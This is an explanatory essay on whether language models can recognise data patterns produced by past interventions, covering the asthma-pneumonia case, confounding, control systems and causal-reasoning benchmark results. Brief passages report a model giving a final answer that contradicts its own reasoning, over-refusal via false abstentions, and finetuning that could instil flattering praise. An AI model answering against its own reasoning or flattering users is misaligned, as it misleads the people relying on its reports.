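# Can language models recognize when their data reflects past interventions?

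## How past decisions leave patterns in data

A policy-generated correlation is a pattern that is present in or missing from data because someone acted on the system according to a rule, and it may change when the rule changes. For example, doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and a thermostat makes a furnace burn more fuel in cold weather. The resulting records reflect both how the body or the house works and how the rule was applied. Anyone who overlooks the rule's effect on the data and then changes the rule can do harm. Large language models are given a lot of data like this, both in tables from users and in their training text. The standard example of the problem is a set of American hospital records from the 1980s in which asthma appeared to protect people from dying of pneumonia.

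### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care costs less and patients are more comfortable. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. Each record held 46 facts from the start of the stay, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma, and recorded whether the patient survived. About 11% died. If a model could identify a large group who almost all survived, those patients would be candidates for treatment at home.

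*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one method, which produced readable if-then rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors would expect the reverse. The paper's explanation is that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. The project then gave up its most accurate models, which were neural networks, because nobody could see what similar patterns they had learned. It chose logistic regression instead, a formula that adds up weighted risk factors. The formula had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find the weight responsible and change it.

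In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues analyzed the same 14,199 patients with a newer type of model that adds up a separate, readable curve for each variable. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the researchers suspected the same cause: such patients may get care earlier and get more of it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the 1990s team had missed the chest-pain pattern because the rule learner happened to produce no rule about it. Caruana and colleagues proposed correcting the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

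None of the 46 variables records what treatment a patient received, so they could not confirm the intensive-care explanation on their own. Caruana and colleagues state it as fact. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), including Caruana, write more cautiously that researchers suspect asthmatic patients received care earlier. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) cites both aggressive treatment and the tendency of people with asthma to see a doctor sooner. The explanation is very plausible, but it came from people who knew how hospitals work rather than from the data.

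In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), Lasko, Strobl and Stead argue that most retellings misidentify the fault. The model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual inpatient care, but the project needed to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers knew the difference. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had already listed the inpatient-only database as a limitation. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption they needed, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption failed for patients with asthma, and Lasko and colleagues criticize the 2015 paper for adjusting the model's weights instead of pointing out the failure.

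The complaint is a little unfair to Caruana and colleagues, who do write that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalized. Caruana's 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, also call the unrepaired model correct for a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls this risk "under current care". Still, the diagnosis by Lasko and colleagues is more useful for deciding what to do, because it identifies the missing data, which are the outcomes of comparable patients at home. Cooper and colleagues had considered randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, but rejected the experiment as unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home.

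### An invented hospital

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma. Its policy is to give intensive care to 90% of the patients with asthma and 10% of the others.

| Patients (invented data) | Care | Number | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 900 | 6% | 54 |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Without asthma | Intensive | 900 | 4% | 36 |
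| Without asthma | Ordinary | 8,100 | 12% | 972 |

Of the 1,000 patients with asthma, 84 die (8.4%). Of the 9,000 others, 1,008 die (11.2%). Asthma looks protective, although patients with asthma die more often than the others within each kind of care. If the managers took the 8.4% as a sign that asthma needs no special attention and gave intensive care to only 10% of these patients, as they do for everyone else, 276 of the 1,000 would die instead of 84. Deleting asthma from the risk model, one of the repairs of 2015, would also lead the managers to underestimate the risk. The model would then assign a patient with asthma roughly the average risk of 11%, when the risk under ordinary care is 30%.

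The same table also gives an estimate of how much intensive care helps. Of the 1,800 patients who got it, 90 died (5.0%), and of the 8,200 who did not, 1,002 died (12.2%), a crude benefit of 7.2 percentage points. This estimate is too low because half of the patients in intensive care have asthma and hardly any of the patients in ordinary care do. For this question asthma is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause (care) and the outcome (death), so that they move together for a reason other than the effect of one on the other.

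The managers need to know what would happen if they decided everybody's care themselves. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for an intervention that sets the variable X to x from outside, which cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. Observing that a patient is in intensive care leaves that link in place, so it is evidence that the patient probably has asthma. Brulé's *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) describes the intervention in a model written as equations, where it replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone.

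If asthma is the only confounder, the adjustment formula gives the result of the intervention. It takes the death risk of each group under the chosen care and averages these risks by the groups' shares of the whole population:

P(death | do(care = c)) = Σₐ P(death | care = c, asthma = a) × P(asthma = a)

If everyone received intensive care, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.2%. If everyone received ordinary care, it would be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 12% = 13.8%. Intensive care therefore lowers the rate by 9.6 percentage points, a third more than in the crude comparison.

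A causal effect is identifiable if one can compute it from the available data given the assumed causal structure. The effect in this example is identifiable, but only just. If the hospital had never recorded asthma, only the 5.0% and the 12.2% would remain. Another hospital could have produced the same two figures by choosing its 1,800 intensive-care patients by lottery, with a true benefit of 7.2 points, and nobody could tell the two hospitals apart from their records. If instead the policy had been strict, with every asthmatic patient in intensive care, the table would have no row for asthma under ordinary care, and the formula needs a number from that row. The real pneumonia data had this gap for every patient, since nobody in the database stayed at home, and no analysis of the 46 variables could fill it.

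This kind of confounding occurs in risk calculators that are in use. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman with a particular set of risk factors, it predicts a five-year risk of 11% if she takes medication for high blood pressure and 8% if she does not. Stopping the medication would not lower her risk by three percentage points. The most likely reason for the difference is that doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which itself raises the risk and which the model leaves out.

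In the invented hospital, asthma leads to intensive care, and intensive care prevents deaths. Care is therefore a mediator, a variable on the causal path from asthma to death. Nothing influences both asthma and death, so the correlation between them is not confounded. Under this hospital's policy, asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying by 2.8 points, and do(asthma = yes) would give the same 8.4% as observing asthma. This effect is causal, but it lasts only as long as the policy. A policy can thus create a correlation without confounding, and an analyst who looks only for hidden common causes will not detect it.

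Whether to adjust for care depends on the question. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that a model with an extra variable for the care received would probably show asthma raising the risk. In the invented table it does, by 2 points in intensive care and by 18 in ordinary care. Those figures show a doctor the effect of asthma when care stays fixed. In other cases, adjusting for an extra variable can mislead. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a study of more than 17 million British adults in which current smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and this probably hid part of the harm. Some policymakers took the result at face value, and France nearly left smokers out of its protective measures.

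### When a policy erases a correlation

Rules can also remove a correlation where there is a strong effect. Take a house in which

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + furnace heat,

with each quantity measured as a deviation from its average. The furnace offsets the weather, apart from small errors, so furnace heat = −outdoor temperature + error. Let the outdoor temperature have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from its average) of 10 degrees, and the error one of 1 degree. Put the second equation into the first and the weather drops out: the indoor temperature is just the error. Its covariance with furnace heat is 1, and the standard deviations of the two are 1 and √101, or about 10.05. The correlation between furnace heat and indoor temperature is therefore 1/10.05, about 0.1. Between outdoor and indoor temperature it is zero.

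Each extra degree of furnace heat makes the house one degree warmer, and if the furnace jammed at a constant setting, the indoor temperature would follow the weather, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees instead of 1. But someone with only these records could conclude that heating barely warms the house and that the weather does not matter. Economists call this example Friedman's thermostat. Brulé traces it to Milton Friedman, who used it to discuss a central bank's control of the money supply.

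Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that this is common because control systems produce it, and they are everywhere. A control system is any device or organism that actively holds some quantity near a set value against disturbances, such as a car's cruise control or a mammal regulating its body temperature. In his simplest simulation, the controller adjusts its output at a rate proportional to the remaining error. The output and the controlled quantity act directly on each other, yet their correlation was 0.002. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, even though they have no direct link, since the controller senses only the quantity it controls.

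Kennaway challenges faithfulness, an assumption behind many methods that infer causes from data. It holds that there is "no causation without correlation". Its defenders usually argue that an effect would be hidden only if two influences cancelled exactly, which would be a freak coincidence. Kennaway answers that a controller's function is to cancel influences. Neither changing the controller's settings nor collecting data for longer restores the correlation. Brulé treats faithful models as the normal case but concedes that people can build unfaithful ones on purpose, though these almost never arise by chance.

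Brulé also sampled random linear models with a common cause, and in about 12% of them the correlation and the causal effect had opposite signs. His real-life example is Arizona, which has a very dry climate and once had the largest share of tuberculosis deaths in the United States. Dry air helped tuberculosis patients, so they moved there. The 12% figure doesn't show that such reversals are rare in records of decisions, because the models' parameters were drawn at random, while patients move for their health and doctors treat according to risk.

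In the toy house, adjusting for outdoor temperature recovers the furnace's true effect of 1, because among days with the same outdoor temperature, the furnace's small errors show up indoors degree for degree. But if the weather data miss a tenth of the variance, because of wind or sunshine, the same adjustment gives an effect of 1/11. Kennaway found something similar in simulation. When a tenth of the disturbance's variance was unmeasured, the correlation between the controlled quantity and the measurable influences on it fell from 1 to 0.13. Better control leaves less variation from which to estimate the effect, and a perfect thermostat would leave none.

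Acting on a system reveals more than watching it. In a test Kennaway describes, one changes something that should affect a quantity and, if the quantity barely moves, looks for whatever else changed to compensate. For example, a candle next to a thermostat will cool the rest of the room instead of warming the thermostat, because the thermostat turns down the heating. This is baffling until one knows that the thermostat is there.

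### Who and what gets into the records

Decisions also determine which cases enter the data. Selection bias is the distortion that arises when a case's inclusion in the data depends on the variables under study. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate it with phone apps that collected reports of covid-19 infections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 1,000 people exercise and that 10% of each half are infected, so exercise makes no difference. Suppose also that 60% of people who are inactive or infected use the app, but only 20% of those who are active and healthy do. Among the inactive users, 30 of 300 are infected (10%), compared with 30 of 120 active users (25%). Exercise therefore looks dangerous in the app's data, even though no one was treated differently.

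The pneumonia database was also selective, since doctors had already decided whom to admit. After admission, someone also has to decide what to measure. Caruana and colleagues noticed that 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for "normal or not measured". They also noticed that a missing blood urea test was associated with a lower predicted risk, presumably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. Lasko and colleagues add that a powerful model can learn what it means that a particular machine took an X-ray or that a laboratory did its test on a weekend. In *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) cite a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did.

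Some past decisions leave recognisable shapes in data, such as jumps at round numbers. Caruana warns that these jumps almost always come from human or policy effects. In the pneumonia data, the risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. He and his colleagues thought the first jump might reflect retirement at about 65, with its change in insurance and habits. They wondered whether the second occurs because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but allowed that it might be an artefact of the model. Only someone who knows when Americans retire would see the first jump as a hint of retirement.

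### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about data into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. The invented hospital example includes a question at each level.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing (observational) | How many patients with asthma die? | 8.4% |
| Doing (interventional) | How many patients would die if all got intensive care? | 4.2% |
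| Imagining (counterfactual) | A patient with asthma survived in intensive care. Would she have died in ordinary care? | Between 26% and 32% likely |

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened to the same case had something been different. Of every 100 patients with asthma, 6 die in intensive care and 30 would die in ordinary care. The answer in the last row is a range because the 6 could all be among the 30, or none of them could be. So between 24 and 30 of the 94 who survive intensive care would have died in ordinary care. Even a perfect randomised trial would leave that range, because no patient gets both treatments.

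Closing this gap requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes and on chance. Such a model determines the answers at all three levels. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that one computes a counterfactual by inferring the chance factors from what happened, changing the equation for the treatment, and then running the equations again with the same chance factors.

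Data from one level are generally not enough to answer questions on the level above. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this result, the causal hierarchy theorem, in 2022. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a version in which the models whose lower level does determine a higher one have measure zero, so a randomly drawn model would practically never be one of them. For the step from seeing to doing, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without assumptions, the observed distribution never determines all the interventional ones.

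Brulé shows why with two small models, which can be put in medical terms. In both, half of all patients have a hidden condition, and doctors give a drug to exactly those patients. In the first model, patients with the condition are harmed if they don't take the drug, and patients without it are harmed if they do. In the second, the drug does nothing and nobody is ever harmed. Both models produce the same records, in which half the patients take the drug and no patient is harmed, so more records would not help tell the models apart. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, half the patients would be harmed in the first model and none in the second.

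Likewise, Brulé points out that nobody can tell from a table alone that a coin toss assigned the treatment; somebody has to know it. For health records, *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves a limit on how far anyone can separate a patient's physiology from the process of care. The observed data do not determine how the underlying physiology relates to outcomes, so they do not determine the effect of changing it.

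Neither a person nor a machine can recognise from the numbers alone that a past policy produced a correlation. This requires knowledge of how the data arose, which may come from the documentation or from general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals hurry asthmatic patients into intensive care. Language models are interesting candidates for this task because their training data includes a great deal of text about hospitals, while a conventional statistical program has no such background information.

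### Four abilities

*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) was an early application of a language model to the pneumonia case. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the curves of a pneumonia risk model in words, and then to look for anomalies. In a preliminary check, GPT-4 had found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. The asthma story is an imperfect test of recognition, though, because so many authors have retold it that a language model may have memorized the lesson and still miss the same structure in data about loans or school grades.

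"Recognise" can also mean several things, and a model that manages one may fail at another. The most basic is reasoning correctly when told how the data arose. Given the invented table and a description of the hospital's policy, a model should get 9.6 points, not 7.2, and recognise that the 8.4% will not hold if the policy changes.

Recognizing a past intervention is harder when the model hasn't been told about it. If the model is given the table but not the treatment policy, it has to draw on its own knowledge to suggest that sicker patients may have received more care. It cannot prove this from the table alone, so a good answer presents it as a suspicion and suggests what further information would confirm it.

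A model may be able to do both and still not flag a pattern. Flagging means stating, without being asked, that the pattern may come from how cases were treated, chosen or recorded. Suppose a manager asks the model only for a list of low-risk patients to send home. Flagging matters a great deal in practice, because a manager who knew to ask about the policy would have little need for the warning.

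The last ability is applying any of the others to oneself. A language model is itself a product of past decisions, because its developers choose the texts it learns from and shape its behavior in post-training (all training after the first stage of predicting large amounts of text). One common method is finetuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If those examples praise every business plan, the model may come to praise business plans too, and that habit reflects its developers' choice just as the low death rate of asthmatic patients reflected their doctors' choice. A model that recognizes the effects of past decisions in hospital tables may not recognize them in itself, since it ordinarily has no such record of its own training to look at.

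## Test questions that describe the causal structure

The oldest tests in this field measure whether a model can reason correctly when told how the data arose, the most basic of the four abilities. They are easy to grade because the designers invent the causal structure and can calculate the right answer. Newer tests add a data table, include unanswerable questions, or leave out how the data arose.

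### Causal graphs put into words

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a program to write CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The program starts from a small causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and chooses a probability for each variable given its causes. It then describes the arrows and probabilities in sentences about an everyday or made-up subject and adds a question from one of Pearl's three levels. An exact solver computes the answer from the graph.

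The following example has the form of a CLadder question, with invented numbers. Frailty makes people more likely to get vaccinated and more likely to die. Vaccination also affects the risk of death, and nothing else matters. Half the population is frail. The vaccination rate is 80% among frail people and 20% among robust people. Among the frail, 10% of the vaccinated and 14% of the unvaccinated die. Among the robust, the figures are 1% and 3%. Does vaccination make death more likely?

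Of the vaccinated, 80% are frail, so their death rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. For the unvaccinated it is 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 3% = 5.2%. Vaccination thus appears to add 3 percentage points. But the question is about an intervention, and frailty is a confounder, so the solver applies the adjustment formula and gives frail and robust people their true shares of one half:

P(death | do(vaccinated)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

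P(death | do(unvaccinated)) = 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 3% = 8.5%

Vaccination lowers the risk by 3 points, and the answer is no. The model has to recognize that the question is about an intervention rather than an observation, pick the right formula and get the arithmetic right. It does not have to suspect that frail people seek out the vaccine, because that is stated in the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) adds that every effect in CLadder's questions is identifiable and that the prompt supplies the probabilities needed. A model can therefore assume that every question has an answer without losing accuracy.

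*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions that contain no numbers. Each question lists which variables in a closed system correlate and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim. A program produces the answers by grouping the possible graphs that imply the same correlations. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every graph in the group that matches the question.

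Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. Only one graph fits, in which A and B both cause C, so the claim "A causes C" is valid. Now suppose all three correlate, but A and B are independent given C. Three graphs fit. A may cause C, which causes B; B may cause C, which causes A; or C may cause both A and B. "A causes C" is true only in the first graph, so the claim is invalid.

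The answer key relies on faithfulness, the assumption that Kennaway rejects for controlled systems. In the thermostat house, outdoor and indoor temperature are uncorrelated, and each correlates with furnace heat. This matches the first pattern above, so the key would falsely imply that indoor temperature causes furnace heat and that the weather has no effect indoors. A model could get full marks on Corr2Cause with a rule that gives wrong answers when a policy has erased a correlation.

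The early scores on both tests are now out of date. On CLadder, where guessing gets about half the questions right, GPT-4 got a little over 60%, and about 70% with a prompt that led it through the steps. None of the 17 models first tried on Corr2Cause did much better than chance. Finetuning raised the scores a lot, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

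### Do models know causes or repeat them?

That drop was evidence in a dispute that began in the same year. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave models pairs of variable names, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 was right about 97% of the time on a standard collection of pairs, 13 percentage points better than the best methods that work from the data. The researchers found signs that the models had memorized part of the collection, but argued that memorization could not explain all of the results, since the models also did well on material written after their training. They proposed that models could supply the background knowledge that analysts otherwise get from human experts, but warned that the models sometimes fail unpredictably.

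Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) gave a less flattering explanation in *Causal Parrots*. Training text contains many statements of causal fact, such as that it gets colder as one climbs, and a model that learns which words tend to go together will learn to reproduce them. On this view, its correct answers reflect correlations between sentences about causes, and it cannot work out a causal relation that nobody has written down.

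The two sides disagree less about the results than about what to expect in unfamiliar cases. Retrieval alone can be very useful when a policy created the correlation and the explanation lies outside the data, as in the pneumonia case. But it will not help with a rule that one company adopted last year, and it can do harm if the familiar explanation is wrong for the data at hand.

To separate the two, a test can keep the causal structure and change the words, or keep most of the words and change the structure. CLadder takes the first approach in versions of its questions that use nonsense words or contradict common sense. In a small example from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented data showing that a drink was either good or bad for health, then changed only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called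 HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whichever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial in all four cases, so its answer depended on neither the name nor the data.

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs questions that mention the same three events in similar wording but have opposite answers. One asks whether more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and its twin asks whether the monsoon season causes both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that answers by resemblance to its training examples will get the test question wrong. Half the pairs have a different causal structure, so that models can't learn that one wording always means "no". In one of these, typing practice does improve typing speed, and the city's budget week is unrelated to both.

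Models trained only on answers did poorly on CausalFlip. Training on written-out reasoning helped, but placing an irrelevant passage before the reasoning hurt these models more than it hurt models whose training had gradually removed the written steps. So some of the apparent reasoning depended on surface patterns in the text.

CausalFlip can detect a model that copies from its finetuning examples. It is less able to detect the parrot that Zečević and colleagues describe, because the sample questions do not state the causal structure. Answering them requires knowing what monsoons do, so a model that had only read about monsoons would pass. For the same reason, the test fits none of the four abilities well. It measures whether a model applies general causal knowledge to a direct question, and it involves no data or past policy.

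### Invented worlds with data tables

CausalDS creates new causal structures and also supplies data. For each of its 953 scenes, a program draws a causal graph, sometimes with hidden variables, and a language model gives the variables realistic names. An auditing model then checks that each arrow is plausible and that the names do not suggest a direct effect where the graph has none. The first model revises the names until they pass, writes a short story that mentions every variable and arrow, and submits the story to a second audit. The program also attaches an equation to each variable, which makes the graph a structural causal model, and uses the equations to generate the data table.

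Harder versions replace some of the variables with several noisy measurements and give the true values for only a small share of the rows, down to 4%. The model under test can write and run code in a sealed computer environment but has no access to the equations.

Language models wrote and audited the stories, so the stories might not match the graphs. To check, Leban and colleagues asked twelve models to reconstruct the graph from the story alone, and the models got the whole graph right in 606 of 612 attempts. The models, including the small ones, thus no longer have difficulty reading a causal structure from clear prose, but they often misjudge whether that structure allows an answer.

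In one scene, farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate. Irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the subsoil affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but nobody has measured it. The question is which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating irrigation's average effect on erosion. The answer can be a list of variables, a statement that no adjustment works but the effect is identifiable by other means, or a statement that the effect is not identifiable. The last answer is correct.

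The subsidy makes this difficult. It is an instrument, a variable that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Because the subsidy is unrelated to the soil, comparing farms with high and low subsidies can reveal the effect of irrigation on the farms whose decision the subsidy changes. But in the story, farmers with impermeable subsoil do not irrigate however large the subsidy is, so the records contain no data on what irrigation would do to their land. The average effect over all farms remains unknown, just as the pneumonia records could not show what happens to patients at home.

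GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly in all three attempts. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, wrongly answered each time that the effect was identifiable. Opus identified the right question but then assumed that the causes combine additively, which would have made the instrument sufficient but is not stated in the story. Kimi K2.6 worked out the correct answer in its reasoning but gave a different one, guessing that "the problem might not be that nuanced".

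### Knowing when to abstain

Leban and colleagues gave the twelve models two exams, three times each. The "realistic" exam is a mix of 100 tasks based partly on published studies. Of these, 34 are scored simply as right or wrong. In 18 of the 34, the correct answer is something like yes, no or a sign, and in the other 16 it is to abstain. The "hard" exam has 200 tasks, of which 97 are scored as right or wrong, and abstaining is correct in 56 of those.

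The table gives each model's average pass rate on these tasks. The other columns show missed abstentions, where the model answered a question that has no answer, and false abstentions, where it refused to answer a question that has one. Both are percentages of the tasks in which the model should have abstained or did abstain.

| Model | Realistic: pass rate | Missed abstention | False abstention | Hard: pass rate | Missed abstention | False abstention |
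|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 39.6% | 0.0% | 65.2% | 30.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 21.8% | 5.7% | 69.0% | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 38.8% | 2.0% | 64.5% | 48.3% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.8% | 41.7% | 3.7% | 78.5% | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 48.0% | 3.9% | 83.9% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
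| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 54.2% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 21.7% | 11.1% |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 72.1% | 41.1% | 10.9% | 71.7% | 19.8% | 16.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 47.9% | 0.0% | 85.4% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | 63.6% | 2.0% | 64.0% | 47.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 66.5% | 52.9% | 5.9% | 57.6% | 34.3% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 65.2% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 44.6% | 20.2% |

On the realistic exam, most models handled the answerable questions almost perfectly, and nearly all the variation in pass rates came from the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra abstained almost exactly when it should, while several otherwise accurate models abstained only about half the time they should have. Newer models are not always more careful, since Kimi K3 failed to abstain far more often than its predecessor K2.6 on both exams.

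Claude Fable 5.1's 68.6% understates its ability because the provider's safety filter blocked some of its responses, and refusals count as failures. Before drawing the hard exam, the researchers showed Fable 686 candidate scenes and removed the 67 that triggered a refusal. Fable had the second-highest pass rate on that exam, after Astra. The two exams contain different tasks, so its 17-point improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the missing refusals.

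The other models also abstained inconsistently across attempts. The realistic exam has five unanswerable questions that ask directly about identifiability. Qwen recognized each one as unanswerable in at least one of three attempts, but recognized only one of them in all three. A user who asks once may easily get a wrong answer even if the model can give the right one.

Across both exams, models answered 796 times that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, and 502 of these errors came from scenes built around an instrument, like the irrigation story. False abstentions were concentrated in scenes with a front-door structure, where a hidden variable influences both treatment and outcome, but the treatment works entirely through a recorded mediator that the hidden variable does not directly affect. An analyst can still estimate the treatment's effect by combining its effect on the mediator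 with the mediator's effect on the outcome. Many models abstained because of the hidden variable. On the hard exam's 30 front-door tasks, the average pass rate was 40.8%, with Astra at 86.7% and Gemma at 4.2%.

Many models, then, seem to associate instruments with success and hidden common causes with failure, without checking whether this holds for the problem they are given. This looks a little like parroting textbook lessons. In a further experiment, Leban and colleagues tested this idea directly on two models. They presented each of ten problems through four different stories, keeping the graph and numbers the same. Kimi K2.6's score barely changed across the stories on eight of the ten problems, and its answers to most numerical problems agreed to ten or more digits. Qwen's score changed on five of the ten.

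In one of those problems the effect was not identifiable, and Qwen answered correctly for three of the four stories. The fourth described rain gauges and satellites that both measure a hidden amount of rainfall. This resembles a setting where a known statistical method uses two such measurements to correct for a hidden confounder, and Qwen answered that the effect was identifiable without checking the method's further assumptions. On a front-door problem, both models wrongly abstained for the same two stories. The experiment is small, with one attempt per story, but it suggests that the answer to the parrot question varies by model. The stronger model relied mostly on the causal structure, and its one large error depended on the story.

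CausalDS grades strictly. Leban and colleagues acknowledge that a model fails if it responds to an unidentifiable effect with a range of possible values, or with an estimate that rests on extra assumptions, though a careful analyst might defend either. Some missed abstentions therefore reflect disagreement about the grading rules. The exam also gives models a lot of help. A task that asks for an average effect explains what to write if the effect is not identifiable, and the story names the hidden variable. CausalDS therefore measures the first ability, reasoning correctly when told how the data arose, in a demanding form. It doesn't show whether a model would suspect a hidden variable that no one had mentioned. It also can't show whether a model would flag a problem, since a typical answer file has a field for the number and none for a warning.

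The models were also overconfident in the numbers they gave. Their intervals were supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the true effect, but only 39% contained it across both exams. In almost three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. This lowered even Astra's score. When numerical answers counted, it came fourth on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

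### Traps in the dataset

CausalPitfalls, a test built by Du and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the second ability, noticing without being told. It has 15 challenges in six groups. Each challenge has five versions of its question and five datasets, each with more than 500 rows generated from known causal structures. The table shows scores for OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the ten models tested.

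| Group | Challenges | Answering directly | Using code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding and spurious associations | Simpson's paradox; selection bias | 41% | 62% |
| Interventions | Observation versus experiment; estimating effects | 45% | 52% |
| Counterfactuals | Predicting outcomes; necessary and sufficient causes | 19% | 17% |
| Mediation | Confounded mediators; mediators in sequence; interaction of treatment and mediator | 58% | 50% |
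| Causal discovery | Direction of cause and effect; uncertain structures | 37% | 27% |
| Generalization | Different populations; change over time; dependence on context; transfer to other domains | 44% | 51% |

In Simpson's paradox, as in the vaccine example, the overall comparison gives the opposite result from the comparison within each group. In one of the datasets, a drug harms both young and old patients but appears to help patients recover overall, because age affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. To earn full marks, a model must recognize age as a confounder, report the effect within each age group and say that the overall figure is misleading.

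The easiest version of the question names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present. Each later version gives less help, and the hardest asks only whether the treatment causally affects the outcome. The easy versions therefore test the first ability, and the hardest tests the second.

Du and colleagues prompted the models in two ways. In direct prompting, a model reads the raw data and answers. In code-assisted prompting, it writes a program to analyze the data and then interprets the output. With direct prompting, o4-mini's average score fell from 61% on the easiest questions to 18% on the hardest. With code-assisted prompting, its score fell from 57% to 33%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 58% to 20%.

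Models thus miss some confounders because they calculate poorly. A model that cannot work out recovery rates from hundreds of rows is unlikely to see a reversal. Using code helped the stronger models, raising GPT-4.1's score on the confounding group from 17% to 47%, but hurt some weaker ones, whose programs often failed to run. Most of the drop between the easiest and hardest questions remained even with code, so these models often knew how to handle a confounder but did not look for one unprompted.

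We can learn little about current models from these scores, because none of the ten models tested is newer than spring 2025, and several are small open models from 2024. The grading is also imprecise. GPT-4o marked the answers, and on a sample of 150 its marks differed from those of human statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum score. That error is tolerable for the easy questions, but it is larger than many of the scores on the hardest ones, which are below 10%.

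Even the hardest question gives the model two advantages that the pneumonia researchers did not have. The word "causally" is a hint that the obvious comparison may not be enough, and in the Simpson's paradox datasets the confounder is a column in the table, so the model doesn't have to think of an unrecorded treatment policy. Because the question asks about causation, a model that adds a causal caveat is answering the user rather than flagging a problem unprompted.

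A test made up of trick questions may also reward a model for suspecting a trick in every question. Du and colleagues gave several models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the figures showed a bias in favor of men. Some models took the difference in success rates as evidence of bias, and others explained it by Simpson's paradox. A careful analysis supports neither conclusion, because women did not apply disproportionately to the more competitive fields and the differences within fields were small enough to be due to chance.

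## Published studies of real policies

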